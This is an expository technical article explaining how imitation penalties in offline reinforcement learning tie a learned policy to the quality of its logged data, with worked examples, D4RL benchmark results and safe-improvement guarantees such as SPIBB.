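# How imitation-regularised offline reinforcement learning depends on the quality of its logged data

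## Learning a policy from logged decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed record of past ones, without trying anything out along the way. The record might hold a robot's earlier trials, a hospital's treatment histories or the clicks on a recommendation service. Ordinary reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, which is slow and expensive on a physical robot. In medicine, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, regard treating patients with a half-trained system as out of the question. Most offline methods keep the new behaviour close to the recorded behaviour, which makes learning workable but also ties the result to the quality of the record.

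A robot arm, for example, might have to lift a mug from a cluttered table. Human operators have steered it through a few thousand attempts, and a computer has recorded every moment. The state, s, is the situation at one moment, here the joint angles and the camera image. The action, a, is the motor command the operator gave. The reward, r, is a number that measures immediate success, here 1 at the moment the mug comes clear of the table and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′. The log is the collection of these records (s, a, r, s′). A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy, π_β, is the policy that produced the log, or the mixture of policies if several operators took turns.

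What the arm should maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a mug that leaves the table ten steps from now is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and one that leaves it after twenty steps about 0.36, so a faster lift gives a higher return. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return when it runs on the real arm.

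### Copying the log and improving on it

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use the log. It ignores the rewards and trains a policy to predict the operator's action from the state, often by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and logged actions. If the operators moved the arm clumsily, the policy therefore learns to do the same. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) describe this heavy dependence on whoever collected the data as a difference between cloning and reinforcement learning.

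Cloning has trouble even when every logged action is perfect. A small error takes the arm to a position that no operator reached, where the log holds no example to copy, and further errors follow. According to Levine and colleagues, if a cloned policy errs at a rate ε on states like those in the log, the best possible upper bound on its expected mistakes over H steps scales as H²ε. If an expert could also label the states that the learned policy reaches, the bound would scale as Hε. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the two expressions come to 100 mistakes and 1. The first figure is a worst case, but it explains why long tasks are difficult for cloned policies.

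Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to train a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the return if the arm takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of Q over the policy's own choices. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the benefit of an action relative to the policy's average behaviour in that state. Suppose the operators grasp the mug by the handle half the time and by the rim the other half, and that the handle grip succeeds in 80% of attempts and the rim grip in 30%. Leaving discounting aside, the state is worth 0.55, the handle has an advantage of +0.25 and the rim one of −0.25. A cloned policy keeps choosing each grip half the time, while a policy that follows the critic always takes the handle and so succeeds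 more often than the operators did.

The learned policy can also combine the best parts of different attempts, which researchers call stitching. One operator may reach the mug quickly but fumble it, while another reaches slowly but grips it well. If both grips start from the same position, the critic can credit the fast reach with the good grip, and the policy can learn to do both. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a learner that combines logged trips from A to B and from B to C into a trip from A to C that the log does not contain. Learning from logs has also worked on real robots. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, which learned to grasp objects from camera images using about 500,000 logged trials, although further practice on the robots improved it considerably.

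### Why a critic goes wrong on a fixed log

The trouble starts with how the critic learns. The usual method does not wait for the end of each attempt; it builds each estimate on the next one. For every record (s, a, r, s′), training moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

The reward in the target comes from the log, but the rest of the target comes from the critic itself. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training corrects Q only at actions in the log, while the target uses its value at whatever action the new policy prefers. The next state s′ is always recorded, but the action a′ may not be. For example, perhaps no operator ever swung the arm at the mug at full speed. The network still extrapolates a value for that action from more or less similar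 ones, and the log has no data to correct it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They attribute it to missing data, to samples too small to show what usually follows an action, and to training that weights actions by how often they occur in the log, regardless of what the new policy would do.

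Taking the maximum over the critic's estimates tends to produce an overestimate, even when the errors for untried actions average zero. Suppose ten untried actions are all truly worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. The average of the ten estimates is about right, but the highest is 0.7 unless all ten are too low, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

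The inflated 0.7 then enters the target for the previous state. With γ = 0.95 and no immediate reward, that target is about 0.67 instead of 0.48, and it feeds into the target for the state before that. Each of those states can add a new overestimate. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes how overestimates compound and spread until the policy is very poor or training collapses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the arm tries the overrated action and drops the mug, which lowers the estimate. When learning from a fixed log, the arm can't try the action, so the error stays.

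Fujimoto and colleagues measured the loss in performance on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm that pairs a policy with a critic, on three logs. The first came from a training run with a lot of random exploration, the second from an expert, and the third from another copy of DDPG that was learning from the log as it produced it. In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that produced the data. The third case is the most informative because both copies learned by the same method from the same data, but only the copy that acted could test its own errors. On the expert log, the learner soon drifted to actions that the expert did not take, because the critic rated them higher.

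*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports the same shortfall on Atari video games, where each log came from a single policy. Levine and colleagues note that conventional methods do work reasonably well on some types of log, but Fujimoto and Gu found that their own method, without its imitation term, performed well only on some logs of random behaviour.

An offline learner aims to improve on the behaviour policy while deviating from it as little as possible, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) notes that these aims conflict.

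### Ways of staying close

An imitation penalty is any term or rule in training that keeps the learned policy near the behaviour policy. The main designs differ in where they apply it.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) introduces BRAC, a framework that penalises the learned policy π for departing from π_β, the policy that produced the log. It can do this by subtracting τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the critic's value, where the divergence is the average of log π(a|s) − log π_β(a|s) over actions drawn from π. A larger τ keeps π closer to π_β, and the policy that maximises this penalised value has an exact formula. The penalty can also be included in the critic's targets, so that departing from π_β late in an episode lowers the value of the actions that led there.

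TD3+BC, the method of Fujimoto and Gu, uses a squared error instead. It modifies the online algorithm TD3 by training the policy to maximise λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where a is the logged action. A larger λ gives more weight to the critic, Q, and so weakens the imitation.

Weighted cloning copies only logged actions but gives better ones more weight. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) multiplies each action's advantage by a constant and uses the exponential of the product as the weight. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains that this constant moves the learned policy between the behaviour policy and a greedy one. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) can extract its policy the same way, but it also replaces the maximum in the critic's target with a state value fitted to the better logged actions, so training never evaluates an unlogged action. According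 to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one setting controls whether this value reflects the average logged action, the best one, or something in between.

BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed alongside their diagnosis, trains an extra network to generate several actions that are likely under the log. The policy adjusts each of these candidates slightly and takes the one the critic rates highest. This resembles cloning if there is one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if there are very many candidates and adjustment is unrestricted.

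Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, changes the critic and puts no explicit constraint on the policy. An added term lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to choose and raises those of logged actions, until the critic's estimate of the policy's value is a lower bound on its true value. Scoring actions below their estimated value when the log covers them poorly is called pessimism. It still amounts to an imitation penalty, because, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes, the amount by which CQL undervalues a policy is a measure of the policy's distance from π_β.

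### The D4RL logs and their score

The standard benchmark for these methods is D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released as a set of logs with simulators to test the learned policies in. Its best-known tasks ask a simulated robot (HalfCheetah, Hopper or Walker2d) to run forward, and each task comes with several logs of different quality. A common scale makes results comparable:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

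Random play therefore scores 0 and a trained expert 100. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that these two reference points are the same for every log of a task, so a score of 40 represents the same performance whether the policy learned from random or expert data. The medium policy reaches about a third of expert performance, according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The table gives Fujimoto and Gu's HalfCheetah scores, averaged over five training runs.

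| Log | Source of the actions | Behaviour cloning | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained policy | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 36.6 | 42.8 |
| medium-replay | all the experience from training the medium policy | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| medium-expert | medium and expert data in equal parts | 67.6 | 97.9 |
| expert | a fully trained policy | 105.2 | 105.7 |

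On HalfCheetah, cloning scores higher when the logged data is better. TD3+BC scores slightly higher than cloning on most logs and much higher on the medium-expert log, where half the data is better than the other half. A critic may help more with mediocre data than the HalfCheetah results suggest, since on Hopper's medium log cloning scored 30.0 and TD3+BC scored 99.5.

### Four kinds of flaw

"Poor data" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

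The simplest case is a log of weak actions. Every operator is mediocre, as in D4RL's medium logs, but the log records what they did completely and accurately. An imitation penalty then keeps the arm's behaviour close to theirs. The critic can move it towards better actions only to the extent that the log contains them, a condition called coverage that theory defines precisely.

When a log mixes good and bad behaviour, the learner has to tell them apart. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that logs often contain both expert behaviour and behaviour irrelevant to the task. Wu and colleagues define the behaviour policy as the frequencies of actions in the whole log, whoever chose them. If nine clumsy operators and one skilled one contribute equal amounts of data, the penalty pulls the learned policy towards one that is nine-tenths clumsy. Fu and colleagues built their mixed logs expecting that methods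 tied to the behaviour policy might fail on data that includes poor attempts. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives this some support, showing that CQL's scores on Walker2d and HalfCheetah fall as the share of random data in an expert log rises.

Sometimes the log leaves out the reasons for decisions. For example, an operator may slow down after seeing that the mug is wet, which the arm's camera does not detect. The log then shows fast and slow grips in states that look identical. If wet mugs slip more often, the slow grips also fail more often, and the critic learns to give them a low value even though slowing down was the right response. D4RL contains milder versions of this problem, such as maze controllers that track which waypoints they have passed, which the log does not record.

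A logged record can be false because a faulty sensor registered a lift when the mug had slipped, or because somebody altered the file. Fu and colleagues did not design D4RL to test for such errors. Their effect depends on which entries are false. Wrong rewards distort the critic's estimates but don't affect cloning, so staying close to competent operators protects the policy. Wrong actions make the imitation penalty itself harmful, because it pulls the arm towards movements that no operator made.

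## How the imitation penalty carries logged behaviour into the policy

An imitation penalty passes logged behaviour on to the learned policy even when the critic is perfect and training runs to completion. The optimal policy under the penalty is a compromise between the actions with the highest critic values and the actions in the log. For the two most common penalties, KL divergence and squared error, a short calculation gives this compromise exactly.

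### The KL penalty rescales the logged frequencies

In any one state, the learner chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − τ · Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/π_β(a)]

The first sum is the policy's average value and the second is its KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Adding a little probability to action a changes the total at the rate Q(a) − τ·log[π(a)/π_β(a)] − τ. At the maximum this rate must be the same for every action the policy uses, since otherwise the learner could gain by moving probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate. The logarithm therefore equals Q(a)/τ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

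π(a|s) = π_β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action starts from its logged share, and its value only scales that share up or down.

Suppose the operators of the robot arm gripped the mug by the rim 70% of the time, by the body 25% and by the handle 5%, and that the three grips have true values of 1, 2 and 4. The table shows the best policy at three penalty strengths.

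| | Rim (value 1) | Body (value 2) | Handle (value 4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 1.40 |
| τ = 4 | 62.1% | 28.5% | 9.4% | 1.57 |
| τ = 1 | 29.4% | 28.5% | 42.1% | 2.55 |
| τ = 0.25 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 4.00 |

At τ = 4 the critic correctly rates the handle four times as high as the rim, but the policy still takes the rim in most attempts. By the formula, a rare action becomes more likely than a rival that is k times as common in the log only if its value is higher by more than τ·log k. The rim is 14 times as common as the handle, and log 14 is about 2.64, so the handle's lead of 3 is enough only when τ is below about 1.14. If the handle made up 0.5% of the log and the body 29.5%, the handle's share at τ = 1 would be 6% instead of 42%.

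An action with a logged share of zero keeps a probability of zero, however high its value, because the value only scales the logged share. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proves this, and also proves that the exact solution has at least as high a value as the reference policy in every state. In practice, an action missing from the log can still get some probability. The learner doesn't know π_β and, in the framework of Wu and colleagues, often uses a cloned policy in its place. If that clone is a bell curve over continuous actions, it gives every action at least a tiny probability, which the exponential can then multiply.

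The guarantee of improvement also assumes correct values, but a real learner has only the critic's estimates. Suppose the handle is loose and the grip is worth 0, but the critic has seen few examples and still estimates 4. The policy at τ = 1 is the same as before and grips the handle 42% of the time. Its true average value is now 0.86, compared with 1.20 for the operators. At τ = 4, the policy's true average value is 1.19, almost the same as the operators'.

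How far such an error can spread depends on τ. Z is an average of exp(Q/τ) over the logged actions, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those terms, and no action's share can grow by more than a factor of

exp[(highest Q − lowest Q)/τ]

With estimates from 1 to 4 and τ = 1, that limit is about 20, but the handle's share grows 8.4 times. At τ = 0.25, the limit is about 163,000.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in its value estimates. They study language models, but their argument rests on the logarithm in the penalty. If a state has two actions and the policy raises the probability of one from 0.1% to 50%, the KL divergence is only about 2.8. They prefer the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio π/π_β itself and is about 249 for the same change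 (as the average ratio minus 1). However, no penalty based only on action frequencies can distinguish a rare action that is overrated from one that is good.

### Squared error pulls towards the average

TD3+BC maximises λQ(s, π(s)) minus the squared distance to the logged action. Take an action made of two numbers, such as the speeds of two joints, with value Q(a) = −‖a‖², so that the best action is (0, 0). The logged actions average (2, 2). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

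−2λa − 2(a − (2, 2)) = 0, so a = (2, 2)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the policy stops halfway, at (1, 1). With λ = 9 it reaches (0.2, 0.2), and no finite λ takes it to (0, 0). The loss in value is 8/(1 + λ)², which falls from 8 for the average logged action to 2 at λ = 1 and 0.08 at λ = 9. In this example the penalty always reduces the value, but the reduction is small when the critic is trustworthy and has enough weight.

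Only the average of the logged actions enters this solution. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) prove this in general in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*. The mean squared distance from a policy's action to the logged actions equals its squared distance to their average plus the variance of the logged actions, which the policy can't change. The penalty therefore affects the policy in the same way for any two logs with the same average, however different their actions are.

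That is a problem when the average is a bad action. Suppose half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right. For a car at position a, the penalty is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The imitation penalty is 1 for driving straight at the obstacle (a = 0) and 2 for either route the drivers took. The policy will avoid the obstacle only if the critic's estimates outweigh that difference. If no driver ever hit the obstacle, the log contains no crash to lower the critic's estimate for driving straight.

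A KL penalty avoids the problem if the policy can represent two separate routes, but many policies can't because they output a single bell curve. Hu and colleagues point out that squared error is a KL penalty for bell curves of fixed width, so such a policy has the same weakness with either penalty. *RAMAC* (2025) describes a related fault in methods that take a cloned action and shift it by at most a fixed distance. When the logged actions fall into several groups, these methods tend to cover the groups poorly, and the distance limit doesn't keep the shifted action among those in the log.

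### The ceiling theorem and its test

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as in the squared-error example, training converges to a policy strictly worse than the best one if the logged action is not the best and λ is finite. The proof is by contradiction. If training converged to the best action, the critic's slope there would be zero, but the imitation term would still move the policy towards the logged action, so training would not have converged. The paper extends the result to KL penalties and weighted cloning, where the policy is worse than the best one because every poor action in the log keeps some probability.

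The paper then tests the claim on the problem solved above, with value −‖a‖² and logged actions centred on (2, 2). This is a bandit problem, with one decision and no later states, so errors can't build up from step to step. The experiment used TD3+BC with squared-error, KL and weighted-likelihood versions of the imitation term, and all three settled between the logged actions and the optimum. The weighted version came closest to the optimum, but penalty strengths are hard to equate across the three forms, so that ranking is weaker evidence than the shortfall all three share. The paper uses the result to motivate replacing poor logged actions during training.

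The theorem describes the mechanism correctly but applies less widely than its wording suggests. It assumes that each state has a single logged action. When a state has several, the squared penalty pulls the policy towards their average, and if the operators' errors cancel out, that average can be the best action even though no operator took it. The proof also requires the critic's slope to be zero at the best action. This can fail when the best action is at the edge of the allowed range, as it may be for a robot that does best with a motor at full power. For example, if actions must lie between 0 and 1, the value is Q(a) = a and the logged action is 0.5, then maximising λa − (a − 0.5)² gives a = 0.5 + λ/2, up to the limit of 1, so any λ of 1 or more reaches the optimum exactly.

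The KL version of the ceiling applies to a policy that samples its actions from the learned probabilities. A robot could instead always take the most likely action. In the mug example, it would then use the best grip in every attempt when τ is below 1.14, and the ceiling would disappear. Above that value, it would always use a worse grip.

Hu and colleagues tested policies in this way on a 7 × 7 grid, where the learner had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The log held 10,000 moves from a behaviour policy that mostly went the wrong way, moving down or left with probability 0.4 each and up or right with probability 0.1 each. By the formula, a useful move becomes more likely than its opposite only when its value is at least 1.39τ higher. In their runs, learning with a fixed KL penalty did worse when τ was large, even though the log contained every move of the shortest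 route.

### Weighted cloning and CQL have the same anchor

Weighted cloning has no separate penalty term, so it can look free of this problem. If each logged action has weight w(a), however, the policy that fits the weighted data best is proportional to π_β(a)·w(a). With the usual weight, the exponential of the advantage divided by τ, this becomes

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/τ)

V(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels and leaves the KL solution again. For the three grips, weighted cloning at τ = 1 gives the handle the same 42%. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2025) describes IQL's policy step as solving a KL-constrained problem and then fitting a network to the solution.

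Implementations often cap the weights, which keeps the policy even closer to the logged behaviour. Choi and colleagues cap them at 100 in their experiments. An action of average value has a weight of 1, so under that cap an excellent action can't become more likely than an average one that is more than 100 times as common in the logged data.

When the logged actions are more varied, the penalty holds the policy less closely to their average. In the bandit, suppose the logged actions form a bell curve around (2, 2) with standard deviation σ in each direction. Multiplying that curve by exp(−‖a‖²/τ) gives another bell curve, centred at (2, 2)/(1 + 2σ²/τ). At τ = 1 the centre is (1.33, 1.33) for σ = 0.5 and (0.67, 0.67) for σ = 1. A clumsier but more varied set of operators can therefore leave the learner better off than a consistent set with the same average, provided the critic scores their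 actions correctly. The squared-error penalty is an exception, because its solution does not depend on σ.

CQL's change to the critic also depends on the logged frequencies. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, write the value after one update as the ordinary target plus

−α · [π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1]

where α sets the strength. An action's value falls if the policy chooses it more often than the log does, and rises if the policy chooses it less often. The value stays the same only where the two frequencies match.

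If α = 1 and the policy grips the handle 42% of the time, as in the table at τ = 1, the handle's share is 8.4 times its logged share, so its value drops from 4 to about −3.4. The rim's value rises from 1 to 1.6, and the body's falls slightly, from 2 to 1.9. The best grip now has the lowest estimate, so the policy chooses it less often and the correction shrinks. With exact underlying values and a single decision, the policy settles when all three corrected values are equal, at shares of 42% for the rim, 40% for the body and 18% for the handle. The numbers for α and τ aren't directly comparable, but an action's share grows linearly with its value under CQL and exponentially under a KL penalty. CQL therefore protects better against a rare overrated action, but it also holds back a rare good one more.

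### How much a nearby policy can gain

A general bound covers all of these methods as long as the learned policy stays close to π_β. It starts from the performance-difference lemma, which *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out for any two policies. Applied to the learned policy and the behaviour policy, it reads

J(π) − J(π_β) = [1/(1 − γ)] · average of A_β(s, a)

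J is a policy's expected return, and A_β is the advantage of an action over the behaviour policy's average. The gain in J from following π instead of the behaviour policy is the expected sum of the small advantages of the actions π takes in the states it visits, with later visits counting for less.

Within one state, the behaviour policy's own choices have an average advantage of zero. The learned policy can gain only by shifting probability from worse actions to better ones. If it shifts a total of δ, the average value rises by at most δ times the gap between the best and worst action. Pinsker's inequality, which *OSIL* (2026) uses in a similar proof, limits δ to √(KL/2). If the KL divergence is at most ε in every state and all values lie between 0 and V_max, then

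J(π) − J(π_β) ≤ V_max · √(ε/2) / (1 − γ)

Han and colleagues give this bound in *PIQL* and use it to explain why weighted cloning has difficulty reaching the best policy when ε is small. In the mug example at τ = 4, the divergence is 0.022, so δ is at most 0.105. With a gap of 3 between the best and worst grips, the gain can't exceed 0.32, and the actual gain is 0.17. *OSIL* uses the same argument in reverse to show that a policy close to the one that generated its data can't be much worse than that policy.

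The bound quantifies how a weak log limits a policy, whose return can exceed the operators' only by an amount that depends on how far it departs from their behaviour. For long tasks, however, the bound is too loose to be much use. No return can exceed V_max, so the bound is informative only when √(ε/2) is smaller than 1 − γ. This requires a divergence below 0.005 in every state with γ = 0.95, and below 0.0002 with γ = 0.99. Even the cautious policy at τ = 4 diverges more than that. Small changes at many steps can add up to a very different route, which is also how stitching can produce large gains from modest deviations.

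The bound also accounts only for how far the policy moved. Whether it moved in the right direction depends on the critic. The bound requires the policy to stay close to the logged behaviour in every state, whereas training usually averages the penalty over the states in the log. If the policy reaches a state that no operator reached, the log has no action there for the penalty to pull it towards.

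The same lemma also gives a reason to use the penalty. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) examines a method that estimates the critic only for the behaviour policy and then improves the policy once. The paper shows that, with an accurate critic, the KL-penalised objective is a lower bound on the true improvement, so maximising it raises the guaranteed minimum improvement. According to the paper, no similar guarantee was known for methods that keep re-estimating the critic as the policy changes, such as TD3+BC.

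### Changing the reference and keeping the log

In most experiments a worse log harms both the critic and the imitation target, so the effect of the target alone is hard to see. Hu and colleagues separated the two effects using four D4RL logs, medium-replay and medium-expert for both Hopper and Walker2d. They ranked the episodes in each log by performance and cloned three policies, from the top, middle and bottom 5% of episodes. They then trained TD3 with a penalty that pulled it towards one of these clones, the reference policy, instead of towards the logged actions. They kept the rest of the TD3+BC method, so little besides the reference policy changes in the comparison.

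On all four logs, the policy did better with the top clone as its reference than with the bottom clone. Each learned policy also matched or beat its own reference, as the theory predicts when the critic is reasonably accurate. The critic could therefore improve on a poor reference, but it didn't make up the whole difference between a poor reference and a good one. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty itself carries weak behaviour into the policy. However, episodes in these tasks end when the robot falls, so the worst episodes are probably short. The bottom clone may have learned from fewer situations as well as from worse actions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

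A policy that matches or beats its reference can still fail every time if the reference can't do the task. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) studies ways of adjusting a finished policy without retraining it, and includes two AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. A cloned policy solved none of 125 episodes in either maze. Every method that started from it, including advantage weighting and guidance by a critic, also solved none. The paper presents this as a diagnostic for the extreme case, not as a fair test of the methods. The result fits the formula, since scaling up the probability of a useful action achieves little when the reference almost never takes it, and a maze needs many such actions in a row.

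### What happens when the penalty is weaker

According to *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong penalty makes the learned policy inherit the behaviour policy's faults, but weakening it too far brings back extrapolation error.

Choi and colleagues tested how loosening the imitation penalty affects scores. They trained TD3+BC on nine D4RL logs (medium, medium-replay and expert for the three running robots) at 18 penalty strengths, with four training runs each. The critic's values were rescaled to an average size of about 1, and λ ranged from 0.1 to 80, where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The mean score was 66.6 for λ up to 3, 41.9 between 3 and 20, and 19.3 above 20. The share of task and setting combinations that averaged below 20 points was zero in the first range, 28% in the second and 67% in the third.

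The best average came at λ = 3, and the authors drew the first boundary there after seeing the results, so the ranges describe the curve and don't test a prediction. At λ = 0.2, where imitation dominates, the average was 62.6. On these logs, far too much imitation lowered the average by a few points, while far too little removed most of it. But the choice of logs favours imitation, since three of the nine come from experts and none from random play. A strong penalty would look worse on a log with little good behaviour to copy.

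*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* shows, in its frozen-policy experiments, that departing from an already good reference can sharply reduce the return. In one setting on Walker2d's medium-expert log, the original policy earned a return of 4,920. All five adjusted versions earned less than 400 and their episodes ended early, even the version that gave 90% of the weight to the original policy. Better actions could have gained little, and small departures were enough to make the robot fall.

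The right strength therefore depends on the log. Hu and colleagues found that high-quality logs with little variety, such as expert logs, needed a larger τ than weaker and more varied logs. This makes the strength hard to set without knowing how good the log is. Wu and colleagues found in early experiments that penalty strength significantly affected performance, so they tried five strengths for each variant of their method on each simulated robot. They chose among them by running the learned policies in the simulator, which a hospital can't do to choose a treatment policy.

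Even a well-chosen penalty strength can be wrong for part of the log. Singh and colleagues showed this in a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the hallways, nearly all the logged moves headed towards the goal, because a wrong move hit a wall. In the rooms, mistakes did little harm and the logged moves went in all directions. The researchers tuned AWR and CQL to their best performance, again by running them in the maze. Both got stuck in the rooms, where they copied the aimless moves too closely. With a weaker constraint, the policies hit walls in the hallways.

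A theorem in the same paper links this failure to a measure of how unevenly a policy departs from the log across states, with more weight on states that the log rarely contains. When the measure is high, a large α is needed to keep the risk of doing worse than π_β low, but a large α also reduces how much the policy can improve. Even the best single α may then leave the policy little better than the operators. The paper reports that D4RL's logs score low on this measure and suggests that this may be why methods that match logged frequencies do so well on the benchmark.

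## What can be guaranteed from an imperfect log

Staying close to the log limits how much a policy can gain, but researchers have also proved two main kinds of guarantee that limit how badly it can do. Safe policy improvement guarantees a return not much lower than the behaviour policy's. Pessimism guarantees a return close to that of any policy the log covers well, even if that policy produced only a small part of the log. The difference between these guarantees matters most when the behaviour policy is poor, because matching it is then worth little.

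### Not much worse than the behaviour policy

Safe policy improvement requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ J(π_β) − ζ

where ζ is the loss in expected return that the user will accept. The obvious method is to estimate from the log how each action changes the state, and then compute the best policy for that estimated model. This works if every state-action pair has enough records, but operators choose some actions hardly ever.

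*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed a way round this, called SPIBB, which sets a threshold of m records. In each state, an action with fewer than m records keeps the probability that the behaviour policy gave it. All the remaining probability goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value. The algorithm then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

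Suppose the log holds 1,000 grips of the mug from the earlier example: 700 by the rim (value 1), 250 by the body (value 2) and 50 by the handle (value 4). With m = 100, the policy still picks the handle 5% of the time and picks the body the other 95%, which raises the average value from 1.40 to 2.10. With m = 20, the policy always picks the handle. If the handle is actually loose and worth 0, the policy with m = 100 still averages 1.90, compared with 1.20 for the operators and 0 for the policy with m = 20.

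The theorem for SPIBB gives the possible loss as

ζ = [4·V_max/(1 − γ)] · √[(2/m)·log(2·S·A·2^S/δ)] − estimated gain

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible return, and the estimated gain is the improvement in the estimated model. A larger m reduces the first term but leaves more actions unchanged.

The thresholds this formula gives are too large to use. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid where the behaviour policy's return was 0.4 and the best possible return was 0.6. Even if the new policy gains the full 0.2 in the estimated model, ruling out any loss at γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 takes about 8 million records per state-action pair. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20. *More for Less* (2023) derives tighter bounds. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) give formulas for these in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using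 Parametric Structure*, and by those formulas the grid would still need millions. They also note that researchers usually tune the threshold instead of calculating it, so the evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds is experimental.

Those experiments repeated training on 100,000 randomly generated logs and measured the worst 1% of the resulting policies. On the grid, optimising the estimated model without SPIBB's rule improved the average return but fairly often produced a terrible policy, sometimes from a large log, because a few actions were recorded only once or twice. SPIBB avoided this except when its threshold was low and the log had only 10 episodes.

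The benefit depended on how good the behaviour policy was. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, the unconstrained method was among the best when the behaviour policy was only slightly better than random, and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. When the behaviour policy was close to optimal, only SPIBB and a looser variant remained safe in the worst 1% of runs.

The looser variant may choose a rarely recorded action less often than the behaviour policy did, but never more often. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) classes it as a heuristic with no theoretical guarantee, yet the variant beat the original in most tests. Rare actions in the test logs tended to be bad, so choosing them less often helped. When a random policy generated the grid logs, the variant did slightly worse than the original.

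SPIBB needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which a hospital does not have for its doctors. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) prove in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that SPIBB can use probabilities estimated from the log instead and still have a guarantee relative to the true behaviour policy.

A more basic limitation is that the guarantee is only relative to the behaviour policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) points out that SPIBB assumes this policy is safe. If the operators drop one mug in three, a policy that also drops one in three satisfies the guarantee. The paper's remedy is to ban actions whose worst-case risk is too high, which requires someone to specify the unsafe states and the possible transitions between states.

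### Close to the best policy that the log covers

In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use a log of a single repeated decision to show why pessimism about actions with few records is necessary. Of the log's N records, all but one are of a good action with a true average reward of 1, and the other is of a bad action with a true average reward of 0. Each recorded reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. When N is large, the good action's recorded average is almost exactly 1, but the bad action's only record exceeds 1 with a probability of about 16%. A learner that picks the action with the highest recorded average therefore picks the bad one about 16% of the time, however large the log.

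A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin b from each average. The margin is proportional to 1/√n for an action with n records, and is wide enough that every true value very probably lies within b of its average. If a* is the best action and â is the learner's choice, then

true value of â ≥ average of â − b(â) ≥ average of a* − b(a*) ≥ true value of a* − 2b(a*)

The middle step holds because â has the highest score after the subtraction, and the other two follow from the width of the margin. The loss is therefore at most 2b(a*), which depends on how many records the best action has, not on how well the log covers the bad ones. If a* makes up a tenth of the log, this bound shrinks in proportion to √(10/N). The same argument works with any other action in place of a*. But the margin allows only for chance, so it doesn't protect against wrongly recorded rewards.

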